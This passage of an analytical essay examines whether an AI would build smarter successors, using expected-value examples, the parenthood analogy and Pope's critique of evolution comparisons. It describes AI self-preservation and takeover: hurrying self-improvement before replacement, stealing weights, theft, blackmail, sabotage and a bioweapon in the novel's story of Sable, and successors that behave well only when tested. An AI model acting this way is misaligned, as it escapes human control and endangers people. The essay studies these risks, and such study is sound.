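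Salib allows that a system might improve by luck or because something outside it selects the better versions, though he expects this to be less reliable than deliberate research. In a footnote, he also grants that people might build narrow tools with no awareness of their own situation and use them to improve AI, which he calls a serious danger. He doesn't count this as self-improvement because the classic argument he is answering is about rational agents pursuing their goals, which excludes tools with no model of their goals.

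That is a fair answer to the classic argument, but it undermines much of his case for a plateau. If tools of this kind can do the research, progress needn't flatten out at human level, whatever the more thoughtful systems would prefer.

A system might also understand the risk but have no goal that a successor would threaten. Suppose a language model's only aim in each session is to do what the user asks. It can explain why a steel collector threatens a paper clip maker. But if the user asks for the most capable successor it can build, building one fulfills its aim, whatever goals the successor then pursues. GPT-4's ability to recite the argument is therefore weak evidence that a similar system would act on it.

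The consequences are even harder to foresee when an AI changes in small steps. An AI that would refuse to retrain itself from scratch might accept a slightly better memory, then a slightly better planner. Its goals could change a lot over a series of such upgrades, even if none of them looked like creating a successor.

### Seeing the risk and taking it

In the table, Salib assumes that an AI that sees the risk will stop. But an AI that sees the risk learns only that its chance of building an aligned successor is below 100%. Whether it should stop depends on whether that chance is below the break-even probability, which depends on what the AI could gain and lose.

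In May 2023 the heads of all three major AI labs signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but they did not hold back from building it. Salib, who opens his paper with the statement, attributes this largely to competition, since each lab expects its rivals to continue if it stops. He hopes that AIs would coordinate better. But even a lab with no rivals could go ahead because it thought the benefits were worth the risk.

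Critics on the forums argued against both Gans and Salib that an AI that values every extra paper clip equally should gamble on building a loyal superintelligence even at poor odds, because it has so much to win. A human researcher who isn't sure of her method can wait for someone else to finish the job, since other people's values are roughly like hers, but the AI knows that nobody else will build a superintelligence that values paper clips.

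AIs with open-ended goals and a lot still to gain have the most reason to improve themselves, but they also have the least reason to be cautious. This weakens the case that a capable AI would hold back.

Salib could argue more strongly for delay than for refusal. His AI pauses to solve alignment, but the break-even rule covers only building now or never building. Suppose an aligned successor is worth 1,000 to the AI, a misaligned one is worth nothing, and carrying on alone is worth 40. If a successor built today has a 30% chance of being aligned, building now is worth 300, so under the break-even rule the AI should build. But suppose a few years' work on alignment would raise that chance to 90% and reduce the value of an aligned successor to 950. If the AI has an 80% chance of surviving the wait, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 950, or 684, and it should wait. If its chance of surviving is only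 30%, waiting is worth about 257, and it should build now. Waiting is the better choice when the chance of surviving is above about 35%.

So whether an AI would hold back depends a good deal on how safe it feels in the meantime. Salib notes that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. He offers this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research, but it is equally a reason for an AI to hurry. An AI that expects its owners to replace it next spring doesn't have time for years of careful work on alignment.

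Another objection is that an AI could improve itself in many ways without putting its goals at risk. It could run on faster chips, learn more about the world or build narrow tools. Salib replies that better hardware is a fairly limited kind of improvement, and that to get it the AI might have to do something as conspicuous as building a semiconductor factory. He also thinks that a mind running at enormous speed might end up with different priorities. That last point is reasonable, but the factory argument is less convincing because an AI could rent or steal existing computers. If improvements like these can carry an AI well past human level, its abilities could plateau much higher than Salib predicts, and people would not be as evenly matched with it as he hopes.

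Some critics add that the difficulty of passing on goals may least deter the AIs that most need deterring. A simple goal such as making paper clips may be easier to pass on than a complicated one resembling human values, so the paper clip AI could build a successor while a well-meaning AI hesitated. It isn't clear that simplicity helps so much. Getting the coin is a very simple goal, but the agent trained to do it in CoinRun learned to run to the right instead.

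### An AI that waits, in fiction

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to improve themselves once they can, but the fictional AI in their 2025 book puts this off to protect its goals. The middle part of the book tells the story of Sable, an AI that a company called Galvanic trains and then loses control of. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable steals its own weights and tries to start recursive self-improvement, but finds that it has an alignment problem. Further training by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights, would change its goals, and it isn't intelligent enough to redesign itself by hand and keep them.

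Sable doesn't get past this until three years after it first emerged, when a breakthrough in interpretability lets it understand its own thinking completely. It then writes a more advanced version of itself with the same memories and preferences, uses the extra intelligence to do so again, and quickly becomes a superintelligence. This delay closely resembles the pause that Salib predicts, including what ends it.

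Sable's pause doesn't help people. While it waits, it gets 2,000 specialized processors through some mixture of theft, fraud and blackmail, without needing a factory, and sabotages rival AI projects. It also has a virus made that kills a tenth of the world's population within six months. Salib wouldn't be surprised that an AI short of superintelligence could do great harm, since he himself warns about hacking, deception and biological weapons. But when he rates the order he thinks most likely as low in danger, he is rating only the danger from self-improvement.

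The story is an illustration, and Yudkowsky and Soares offer only its ending as a prediction, but one detail bears on Gans's model. To design the virus, Sable builds a biomedicine specialist that is smarter than Sable in that field and constrained to follow orders. Gans's paper clip AI would switch on a research specialist but refuse to switch on a power specialist. Sable's specialist could count as either, because its research gives Sable power over everyone else. Sable can risk building it because it is narrow and obedient, even though Sable can't yet make a full successor that it would trust.

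## The case from parenthood

Most of the arguments so far count a successor with different goals as a loss to its builder. Parents look like a counterexample. They know that a child may grow up cleverer than they are and reject much of what they believe, and they have the child anyway. Writers on AI have drawn on this comparison for decades, but they use it to support different claims:

- The *motivational claim* is that humans knowingly have children who may surpass and disagree with them, so an AI could knowingly build a successor that might do the same.
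- The *causal claim* is that a good upbringing passes on good values, so careful raising would align a successor.
- The *evaluative claim* is that a maker should accept descendants whose values differ from its own.

None of these follows from the others. A mother can want a child while doubting that her example will much affect how the child turns out. A father who is sure he can pass on his faith may be unable to accept a son who leaves it. Plenty of people believe they ought to accept their children's choices but find they can't.

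### Humans as the parents

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the machines of his day to newborns that still needed parental care. He expected them to become as complex as people within a century and then go further. Once they could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, humanity's "artificial progeny" would take its place, and human culture would pass from one generation of machines to the next without any need for human biology.

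In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a synopsis of his later book *Robot*, Moravec grants that robots could displace people from existence rather quickly, but says this alarms him less than it does many others because he considers the robots our children. He thinks we should give them every advantage and "bow out" when we can no longer contribute, though he hopes for a comfortable retirement first. Some children agree to look after elderly parents, and with enough planning and maintenance, we might likewise create "tame" superintelligences to support us for a while. But he thinks the future belongs to the "wild" ones, which nobody constrains.

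Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reaches a similar view by a different route. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession to AIs, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
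4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

These steps don't depend on parenthood, or on any AI wanting a successor. Sutton makes the comparison when he discusses how people should feel about the result. He thinks it is up to us whether to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to be horrified because they are not us.

In these arguments, humans are the parents and AIs are the children. Moravec and Sutton both predict that AIs will design other AIs, but neither Moravec's evolutionary story nor Sutton's four steps gives an AI a motive for doing so. The claim that an AI would want to build smarter successors puts the AI in the parent's place, so it needs an assumption about what that AI values.

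### What a willing parent has to value

Under the break-even rule, an AI that values the existence of a divergent successor more than carrying on alone will build one whatever the chance of alignment. Suppose it scores an aligned successor at 100 and carrying on alone at 40, as before, but a divergent successor at 60. The threshold is then (40 − 60) / (100 − 60), or −0.5, and no probability is that low. Even if the successor were certain to have different goals, the AI would get 60 by building and 40 by not building. With these values, Salib's cautious AI could see the whole danger, have no idea how to align a successor, and still go ahead.

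Under the rule, the builder scores outcomes by its present goals, so an AI that cares only about paper clips has no reason to give a steel collector a score of 60 just for having built it. It would need another final goal that the steel collector satisfies, such as wanting this particular mind to exist and do well, or wanting there to be more capable minds in general. The fictional Agent-4, which likes AI progress for its own sake, has a similar goal.

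A mother who welcomes a child likely to disagree with her is still pursuing her own goals, because having the child is one of them. Similarly, an AI with parental goals would be acting on them when it built a successor that didn't share its other goals. The motivational claim is therefore compatible with the view that agents act on their present goals.

The orthogonality thesis implies that an AI could have parental goals, and human parents show that at least one kind of intelligent agent does. These points are enough to rebut the claim that no sensible agent would create a more capable one without a guarantee of its values. But they show only that such an AI is possible. To predict that a particular AI would build a successor for parental reasons, we would need evidence that it values successors as parents value their children.

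A single score for a divergent successor also covers very different outcomes. Patel pointed out to Sutton that Nazis were human too, and that people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing over power to it. So kinship alone doesn't determine the score. Suppose the builder gives 60 to a successor that differs from it peacefully and −100 to one that ruins everything the builder has achieved. If a divergent successor has a chance r of being ruinous, Vm is 60 − 160r, which stays above 40 only while r is below 12.5%. Even a builder with quite strong parental feelings would therefore have to estimate how dangerous a divergent successor was likely to be, and if the risk exceeded 12.5%, the chance of alignment would matter again.

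A builder with no affection for its offspring can also be indifferent to the odds of alignment if it thinks the present is bad enough. Sutton told Patel that people's openness to change depends on how good they think things are now, and that he thinks things are pretty bad. In the break-even rule, Sutton's view corresponds to a low V0. A builder that scores the status quo at 10 will build a successor that it scores at only 20, whatever the chance of alignment. Patel replied that someone unhappy under the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer before supporting it, since the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes. His reply is fair, because a bad present is a reason to build only if the successor is likely to be better.

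The economist Robin Hanson gives a different reason for thinking V0 is lower than people suppose. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he says that human cultures are very flexible and have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If it does, our human descendants will soon have very different values from ours, and some of us may live to be in conflict with them. People who refuse to build AI because it would be unaligned are therefore comparing it with a future that would also be unaligned.

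This may be true of human societies, but it is harder to apply to an AI deciding whether to build a successor. If the AI could keep its present software running, its goals might last without a new generation. Its V0 could then be high for the very reason Hanson thinks ours is low.

Sutton also expects AIs to be wary in a similar situation. He imagines an AI that uses extra computing power to copy itself and sends the copy off to learn about something new. When the copy reports back, the original may want to merge the new knowledge into its own mind. But the copy may have changed too much, and the knowledge might contain viruses or hidden goals that take over the original. Sutton thinks this will become a big concern, even though he is relaxed about humanity's own successors.

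Parents can be happy for a daughter to change her religion without wanting to be converted themselves. This suggests that the claim that a capable AI would want to build smarter successors fits an AI that builds a separate successor better than one that rewrites itself, because rewriting leaves no separate parent to be pleased with the child.

### Raising a successor well

De Kai, a pioneer of machine translation, is the most literal advocate of the causal claim. In the preface to his book *Raising AI* (2025), he describes people as "parental guardians and role models" for AIs that imitate and amplify their behavior. He worries mainly about the AI already used in social media, search and chatbots. He argues that these badly raised AIs learn fear from people and feed it back to them, at a time when AI is also making weapons of mass destruction easier to get. He asks everyone to recognize that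 "we are the training data" and to behave accordingly, and he wants AIs that help people understand how other groups see things.

On this account, AIs take on values through imitation. De Kai's example shows that imitation passes on what people do even when they don't mean to teach it, since nobody set out to raise fearful AIs. An AI that raised a successor by example would have the same problem. Suppose the paper clip AI spends most of its day being polite to customers because that keeps the factory open. A successor that learned from a record of this might value politeness and have no interest in paper clips. Raising by example aligns a successor with its maker only if the maker's behavior reveals the goals it wants to pass on.

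In *Raising an AI Teenager*, Catherine Stinson discusses Ted Chiang's story "The Lifecycle of Software Objects", in which humans raise digital creatures called "digients" from birth to adolescence. The digients play, explore the real world in a robot body and spend years with people who care about them. Stinson contrasts this with the usual training of language models, which she compares to an old-fashioned schoolroom where the teacher raps pupils' knuckles for wrong answers. She suggests that AIs that were parented well and given this kind of experience might be able to make their own decisions, and might deserve the right to do so.

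Much of this concerns competence. Social experience would teach an AI to navigate human society, which is different from making it care about the people in it. But trusting the AI would make little sense unless its upbringing also improved its values. Upbringing would also be slow. One of Chiang's caretakers reflects that the common sense a person gets from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to create. If that is right, a builder that relied on upbringing would face the same trade-off as one that delayed building to work on alignment.

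Hanson extends the causal claim to AIs that make other AIs. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he uses "genes" for whatever parts of people shape their own behavior and that of their descendants, and argues that for at least ten thousand years most of these have been in culture rather than DNA. People want AIs to share their world, so they are giving AIs tendencies to value things such as laughter, friendship, law and liberty. When those AIs help build better ones, they will tend to pass on the same features.

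Such a broad inheritance could survive many more generations than an exact goal, but it might not satisfy the builder. Two AIs could both value law and friendship and still want the same metal for different purposes, much as two countries with similar cultures can fight over a border. Hanson was also less confident about upbringing in his 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, where he says parents have long tried to imprint their values on their children, "with modest success".

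Patel's version is even more modest, which makes it more useful. He told Sutton that it would be inappropriate for parents to decide that their son will be president and their daughter will run Intel, but that they can reasonably try to give both children values robust enough that they behave decently if they become powerful. He would like AIs, for instance, to be honest and to refuse requests that seem harmful. When Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on, Patel said he didn't think so, but that this doesn't stop people giving their kids a good education. Sutton accepted teaching general principles and added that change should be voluntary where possible, but he still expected children to develop values that seem strange to their parents.

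An upbringing like this could help a builder even if it didn't change the chance of alignment. Suppose a builder has a 30% chance of making an aligned successor, which would be worth 100, while carrying on alone is worth 40. If a divergent successor is worth nothing, building has an expected value of 30, and the builder should hold back. Now suppose a good upbringing would make a divergent successor honest and peaceful, raising its value to 30. With the chance of alignment still at 30%, building is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 30, or 51, and the builder should go ahead. So people who say that AIs need raising may mean that it might make a successor share its maker's goals, or that it might make a successor less dangerous if it doesn't share them.

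Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* quotes the writer David Brin's observation that every generation creates beings that start out helpless and may become stronger and more brilliant than their parents can imagine. Brin doubts that any mind can cure its own delusions, so he hopes for many powerful AIs that compete under civil rules and hold one another to account.

Michael Anissimov objected that an AI might not care about an invitation to join society, because the motives that make people care evolved over millions of years in social groups. The Foresight post answers that AIs needn't be grateful, because the advantages of belonging to a civilization are so great that joining would be their only rational choice. This argument is plausible for an AI that needs to trade with others. But in Gans's jungle the strongest agent can take what it wants, so an AI that strong would have much less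 reason to join.

### Accepting descendants who differ

In a 2012 comment, Hanson argues for the evaluative claim by rewording a warning from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. They had written that a superior AI might incidentally destroy what humans value unless someone programmed it to preserve those things. Hanson replaces "AI" with "descendant" and argues that hardly anything changes. He reasons that values have changed faster as technology has advanced faster, so older generations increasingly live alongside younger ones that are more powerful and that they dislike. He thinks it matters little whether the descendants are machines or "biological meat."

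He calls people who want to prevent this by thoroughly controlling values "value totalitarians". He says that parents teach their children values, but people are revolted by the idea of brainwashing children so thoroughly that they can no longer question what they learned. He also distrusts the concentration of power needed to stop anyone else from making descendants with unapproved values. Still, he concedes that such control should be considered as an option.

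The forum user who reposted the comment replied that one could also call a computer virus a "child", but that wouldn't mean people should treat it like one. The user also made a better argument. If developers can build either an AI that is friendly to humans or one that isn't, choosing the friendly design may look like brainwashing, but choosing the other design determines the AI's values just as much. Developers who decline to think about an AI's values still shape them through the design they choose. An AI building a successor would likewise shape its successor's values, even if it were indifferent to them.

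In the Quillette essay, Hanson appeals to evolution instead. Natural selection tends to favor instincts to support one's descendants, even very different ones, so he calls it "a huge evolutionary mistake" to fight AIs because they are strange. He compares this to banning people from leaving Earth in case those who settle in space one day outnumber those who stay. Before anyone settles in space, he says, both groups are possible descendants, and evolution gives no general reason to prefer either.

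But selection favors whichever instincts spread, and people need a further reason to follow them. Couples who use contraception also go against selection, and few of them think that makes it a mistake. Hanson's conclusion also relies on the causal claim, since he counts AIs as descendants on the grounds that they will carry on our cultural "genes". An AI that kept none of them wouldn't be a descendant in his sense, so this argument would give no reason to favor it.

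Sutton is more permissive. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that, at a 2023 conference in Toronto, Sutton called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones. He proposed treating some advanced AIs more like citizens than tools, though not systems such as self-driving vehicles. He thinks people and AIs could get along despite having different goals, as people do with each other.

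Sutton went further in comments for a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes at length. He asked whether parents would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the writer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton said there was nothing sacred about human DNA, and that if people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he thought it would be OK.

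Others accept successors only on conditions. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella runs symposiums on what he calls a "Worthy Successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life, according to a report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. The blogger Scott Alexander considers more specific conditions in *Should The Future Be Human?*, namely whether AIs would be conscious, be distinct individuals, and have art and curiosity. He notes that even a paper clip maximizer would study physics, but only to make better paper clip machines.

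On these views, a successor can differ a good deal from its maker but must still meet a standard. A builder that adopted such a view would have to estimate the chance that its successor would be worthy, rather than the chance that it would be aligned. The chance of a worthy successor may be higher, because more kinds of mind would qualify, but the builder would still need some way to tell which minds do.

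Even if the evaluative claim is right, it concerns what a maker ought to accept, not what an AI would want. The paper clip AI might agree fully with Hanson and Sutton and still decline to build a steel collector, because agreeing with them doesn't help it make paper clips.

The evaluative claim would affect an AI's choice only if the AI cared about acting rightly and accepted the claim. A carefully aligned AI might well do both. If it came to share Sutton's view, it could knowingly build a successor that cared about neither its own values nor those of the people who aligned it, and believe it was behaving like a good parent.

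## Where the comparison with children holds and where it fails

People who have a child without knowing what it will value take several things for granted. The child will have a human brain, and its parents will probably love it. It will be roughly as clever as they are and will need them for many years. It will also grow up among millions of other people who can stop it if it becomes violent. An AI that builds a successor may not be able to rely on any of these things.

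### The same kind of brain

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that people could not make an AI kind just by giving it loving parents. He compared upbringing to the cold weather that makes some animals grow a thick coat. These animals need more biological machinery than animals with a thick coat all year, because they also have to detect the cold and respond to it. But someone who sees only the cold and the coat may conclude that the cold alone produced the coat. Similarly, if kind treatment tends to make children kind, that is because evolution gave them brains that respond to it by becoming kind, and people easily overlook this because every child has such a brain.

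Children also do more than copy what is around them. Those who grow up hearing a mix of incomplete languages turn it into a full language with its own grammar. Soviet schooling and propaganda failed to produce perfectly selfless workers. Some people who raised wolves or chimpanzees from birth as members of the family, with plenty of affection and firm rules, have been badly hurt.

Part of Yudkowsky's argument is dated. He imagined programmers writing an AI's responses line by line, and saw no reason for them to include a sulky teenager's resentment. A language model instead learns from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about how people respond to kindness and cruelty, so it may pick up some humanlike responses without anyone planning them.

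But Yudkowsky's main point doesn't depend on how people make the AI. When Hanson asked whether a grown AI would at least depend on the environment in which it was raised, Yudkowsky replied that this would depend on how its programmers had built it to respond to that environment. In a modern system, earlier training would shape that response instead, but upbringing alone still can't determine how the AI turns out. Some researchers therefore propose copying human social instincts into a machine before raising it in a family. That would require a much better understanding of how those instincts work in the brain.

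Whether an AI and its successor have the same kind of "brain" depends on how the AI builds the successor. If it copies its own weights and trains the copy a little further, the two will start out more alike than any parent and child. If it invents a new architecture and trains it from scratch, it may be more like a person raising a chimpanzee. An AI that wants a large improvement may need the second method, and would then lack the resemblance to its successor that makes the comparison with parents attractive.

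A shared design also doesn't guarantee shared goals. The CoinRun agents learned to run to the right or to look for the coin depending on where the coin had been in training. Human brains come prepared to learn from the people who look after them, but two AIs with the same architecture might have no equivalent.

### Where a parent's attachment comes from

Parents love their children largely because natural selection favored ancestors who looked after theirs. The first AI able to build a more capable successor will have no such ancestry. It might still care about successors because it learned to from human writing, or because its training rewarded it for improving AI systems, but neither is the same as millions of years of selection for parental care.

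Selection might eventually act on AIs too. If AIs that like building successors build more of them, and the successors inherit that preference, then after many generations most AIs will have it. But this would favor building successors, not necessarily caring about them, just as selection has produced many fish that lay thousands of eggs and don't look after them.

People who are unsure about having a baby often love it once it arrives, and they can expect this when they decide. A woman can therefore rate having a child unlike herself highly, because she expects to love whatever child she gets. The paper clip AI has no reason to expect that it will love what it builds. If it did expect that building a steel collector would make it fond of steel collectors, it would see that as another reason not to build one, since it would then care less about paper clips.

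For most of history, people who wanted sex had children whether or not they had considered what those children might believe. Better evidence for the motivational claim comes from people who know that children often disagree with their parents and still give up reliable contraception to have one. Many people do this, although they have an attachment to children that an AI may lack.

### How much cleverer a child can be

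Parents also have a rough idea of how clever their child will be. As an illustration, suppose both parents have an IQ of 130. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Suppose also that:

- the heritability of IQ is 0.5, which here means that half the variation in scores comes from genetic differences whose effects simply add up;
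- people choose partners without regard to IQ;
- nothing else makes relatives alike.

The parents score 30 points above average. On these assumptions, their child's expected score is half as far above average, at 100 + 0.5 × 30 = 115.

Among children of couples with the same average score, the standard deviation is about 14. The standard deviation in the whole population is 15, so the variance is 15² = 225. The average score of two unrelated parents has half that variance, 112.5. Children typically score half as far from the population mean as their parents' average, so differences between couples account for 0.5² × 112.5, or about 28, of the variance among children. The remaining variance is about 197, and its square root is about 14.

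So the child has about a 14% chance of scoring above 130, and the same chance of scoring below 100. The chance of outscoring both parents by 30 points or more is only about one in 1,500. If both parents instead had an IQ of 100, the child would have a 50% chance of outscoring them, but only about a one in 60 chance of doing so by 30 points or more.

Real families are more complicated. People tend to choose partners of similar intelligence, estimates of heritability vary, and a bell curve is least reliable at the extremes. But a father whose daughter's IQ is 30 points higher than his can still follow most of what she does, and can ask other clever people about the rest.

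No child has a brain ten times the size of its mother's, but an AI building a successor can't rely on a limit like that. A machine could have ten times as many simulated neurons as would fit in a human skull. The AI is building the new system because it wants something more capable, and it can throw away any design that falls short. It might then be unable to follow its successor's reasoning or to tell whether the successor was being honest.

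The AI could choose to make smaller improvements, each no bigger than the gap between a parent and a bright child. But these could still accumulate, because each AI can start from everything the previous one gained. In the illustration, a clever family's lead shrinks as its members marry outside it.

### How much parents pass on

A builder also needs to know whether its successor will share its values. Human parents give their children genes, a home and years of attention, yet the children's values often resemble their parents' only weakly.

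*Familial Similarity and Heritability of Personality Traits and Life Satisfaction*, by Mõttus, Kandler and colleagues, studied this in Estonia. The researchers recruited more than 1,000 pairs of relatives, over 2,500 people in all, from a national collection of health data, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Inherited traits can be overstated, study shows*. The participants rated themselves on five broad personality traits and on life satisfaction. Someone who knew them, usually a partner, rated them too, which made the measurements more accurate than self-ratings alone.

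Mõttus and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.20 between parents' and children's personality traits. Earlier studies had usually found 0.15 or less. At a correlation of 0.20, if agreeableness follows a bell curve, a parent who is more agreeable than average has about a 56% chance of having a child who is too, compared with 50% for an unrelated child. *Using Response Surface Analysis to Interpret the Impact of Parent–Offspring Personality Similarity* reports similar correlations, from 0.10 to 0.23, for narrower traits in adolescents, such as impulsiveness and self-discipline.

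Genes can be important even when these correlations are low. Medical Xpress (2024) quotes Mõttus as saying that about two-thirds of the reasons people differ in personality have something to do with genes, but that this is "not enough to make parents and children much more similar than strangers." One reason is that a child gets only half of each parent's genes. Another is probably that some effects depend on combinations of genes, which inheritance breaks up. The study attributes about 40% of personality differences to genetic effects that simply add together. In the simple model used for IQ above, the correlation between one parent and a child is half of that, or 0.20.

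Parents seem to have more influence on their children's values, such as politics and religion, than on their personality. It is hard to tell whether a child agrees with its parents because of how they raised it or because of the genes they gave it, but adoption helps to separate the two. If families adopt unrelated children, and agencies don't match children to similar families, any resemblance between adoptive parents and children must come from the environment.

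Willoughby, Giannelis and colleagues (2021), in *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, used this approach with 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. For most of the seven attitudes they studied, they found evidence that both parents influenced their children through genes and through the environment. The genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism, and the effects of the home were largest for overall political orientation and egalitarianism. So upbringing can still influence people's politics well into adulthood, but some of parents' influence comes through genes, which they don't choose.

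Twin studies also suggest that political attitudes are partly inherited. They compare identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins agree with each other more than fraternal twins do, that suggests genes matter. *An Exploration of the Differential Effects of Parents' Authoritarianism Dimensions* reports that several such studies attribute about 50% of the variation in attitudes on a number of political issues to heredity.

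Parents' religious influence can last into their children's old age. *Tracing the Religious Life Course* (Silverstein, Hwang and Blankholm, 2020) used data on 385 baby-boomers who were between 16 and 26 in 1971. Those whose parents were more intensely religious that year tended to be more religious in old age, because they had already been more religious in early adulthood and midlife. Unlike the adoption study, this one doesn't separate upbringing from genes. Even when both parents are religious, their children's religiosity differs significantly from theirs, according to research reviewed in *The distance between the religious values of parents and those of children*.

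These correlations measure how closely differences between parents match differences between their children, and they leave out what nearly everyone has in common. A conservative father and his socialist son both feel hunger, want friends, dislike pain and mostly don't want to see strangers suffer. Their disagreements are very small compared with the range of goals a mind could have. For this reason, none of these figures should be used as the chance that an AI's successor comes out aligned.

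The comparison with parenthood makes misalignment look milder than it might be. Parents who say they would accept a child with different values are normally thinking of a different religion, political party or an unusual career. If training does not give a successor the kind of common ground that parents and children share, its goals could differ from its maker's much more than that, and the maker should not base its attitude to a misaligned successor on how parents feel about such a child.

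### Years of dependence

A human child starts out helpless and grows up slowly. *How to Raise Your Artificial Intelligence*, by Belshaw, quotes an interview in which the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discuss the long childhoods of large-brained animals and the many carers who look after their young. A long childhood gives parents years to notice problems with a child's values while the parents are still bigger, richer and better informed than the child.

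For an AI, the nearest equivalent to raising a child is training a successor, and the AI is in some ways better off than a parent. It can save a copy of the successor at every stage, stop the training, and go back to an earlier version. Parents who find that their ten-year-old has become cruel can't go back to the nine-year-old and try something else. The AI can also run the same test on a thousand copies of the successor.

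A successor could finish training already more capable than its maker, so there might never be a long period when it was competent enough to show what it would do with power but still weak enough to correct. It might also behave well in tests because it knew they were tests, as a teenager might behave well at home.

Children also keep changing after they leave home. Someone who moves to a distant city often adopts habits and beliefs that suit life there, whatever their parents think. A successor that keeps learning from the world will change in a similar way, and its maker can't choose everything it learns from. The comparison holds well here, but it gives the maker a reason to be cautious.

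Human parents can't put off having children until someone discovers how to guarantee their children's values. An AI may be able to wait many years, provided that nobody switches it off. We therefore can't infer from the risks that human parents take which risks an AI would take if it could reduce them first.

### A society that can restrain one child

If a child grows up to be dangerous, neighbors, employers, courts and police can usually limit the damage, because no one person is stronger than all of them together. This is a large part of why it is reasonable to have a child without knowing what their character will be.

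An AI's successor may not face the same restraint. Other systems of similar ability might hold it in check, much as Brin hopes, but they can't if it is far stronger than all of them. Its maker is then in the position of the weaker party in Gans's jungle. Society's restraint therefore weakens as the gap in ability grows, so a modestly improved successor in a world full of comparable AIs is more like a child than a superintelligence with no rivals is.

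AI successors also differ from children in that they can be copied. If each of a million children has an independent 1% chance of growing up violent, about 10,000 of them will, almost certainly between 9,700 and 10,300, and a society can plan its police and prisons accordingly. Suppose instead that an AI builds one successor with a 1% chance of being violent and runs a million copies of it. If the copies all behave alike, there is a 99% chance that none of them is violent and a 1% chance that all of them are. The expected number is 10,000 in both cases, but a police force that planned for 10,000 violent copies would be unprepared for a million.

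### Natural selection as the maker

People who think an AI should be wary of building a successor often compare the AI instead to natural selection, and the successor to humans. Selection has no intentions, but it favors traits that increase *inclusive genetic fitness*, roughly an organism's success in passing on copies of its genes, including through its relatives. It produced people who want food, sex and company, and who use contraception to have sex without having children.

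Salib treats this as a case of goal misgeneralization. Before Darwin, nobody knew that selection favored fitness, and finding out has hardly changed anyone's priorities. Salib asks how many people would give up the goal of not starving to guarantee that their descendants would be 20% more fertile. His point that concrete goals are easier to plan around applies here too, since people can decide what to do first thing in the morning by thinking about food, but hardly by thinking about how many descendants they will eventually have.

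Natural selection produced parental love while selecting for fitness. One speaker in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about natural selection and AI training, says that this love's connection with fitness is much weaker in industrial societies, where people have more ways to put their loved ones' well-being first. A couple might have one child rather than six so that they can pay for a good education. The example of parents is supposed to show that divergent successors are acceptable, but on this comparison parents are themselves successors that diverged from what selection favored.

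But natural selection may be a poor model for how anyone makes an AI. The best-known objection comes from Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in AI ability that leaves alignment behind.) Pope points out that evolution works at two levels:

1. Selection slightly changes the genes that determine how a brain starts out and what it finds rewarding.
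2. Each brain then does its own learning, over a lifetime.
3. The animal dies, almost everything it learned is lost, and the next generation starts again.

If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes a single step. Selection therefore has very little control over what any individual learns. Developers, by contrast, adjust an AI system's network directly throughout training.

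Pope also denies that contraception is an example of goal misgeneralization. In the maze experiment, researchers trained an agent in one kind of maze and then tested the same agent in another. But modern people grew up in the modern world and learned from what they found rewarding there. Pope describes ancestral and modern humans as different "training runs" of the same system, so we can't infer from the differences between them how one trained system will behave in a new environment.

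He says a developer could repeat evolution's failure only by creating a learner whose rewards were not based on human values, giving it billions of times more optimization power than the process supervising it, and leaving it alone. He compares worrying about this to worrying that ordinary cars will explode because one company used landmines as hubcaps.

Critics replied that Pope had gone too far, because rejecting a comparison once its mechanism has been explained and a difference found would rule out most historical comparisons. Pope answered that he objected only to particular ways of arguing from evolution to AI. Another reply disputed his account of evolutionary history. A more recent suggestion is that AI training has moved closer to the two-level pattern, since models now reason at length between weight updates. The resemblance is limited, because those updates still change the model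 that did the reasoning.

Selective breeding may be a better comparison, as one writer has argued. Like AI developers, breeders choose both the animals' surroundings and which behavior to reward. Over thousands of years, they turned wolves into dogs, most of which are friendly and rarely attack people. This is encouraging, but it isn't obvious what dogs would do with superhuman intelligence, and they might decide to replace their owners.

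Pope's objection is a good reason not to use contraception to predict how badly an AI's successor would turn out. There is still reason for caution, because the agent that collected useless keys went wrong in ordinary AI training. An AI that plans to train its successor would learn more from experiments like that one than from the history of wolves or humans.

Pope thinks that how a person learns over a lifetime is a much better guide to AI training than evolution is. That would support the comparison with children, but the maker of a successor has a kind of control that parents lack. Parents can praise or punish a child, but they can't change what its brain finds rewarding, and children's brains sometimes reward cruelty or cheating. Whoever trains an AI chooses what to reward, though choosing the right reward may not be enough.

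### When an AI would be most like a parent

Human parents show that an intelligent agent can choose to make another without a guarantee of what the other will value. But they take that risk when the child will be about as capable as they are, share most of their basic motives, and live among people who can restrain it. Their choices are weak evidence about what a sensible agent would do without those protections.

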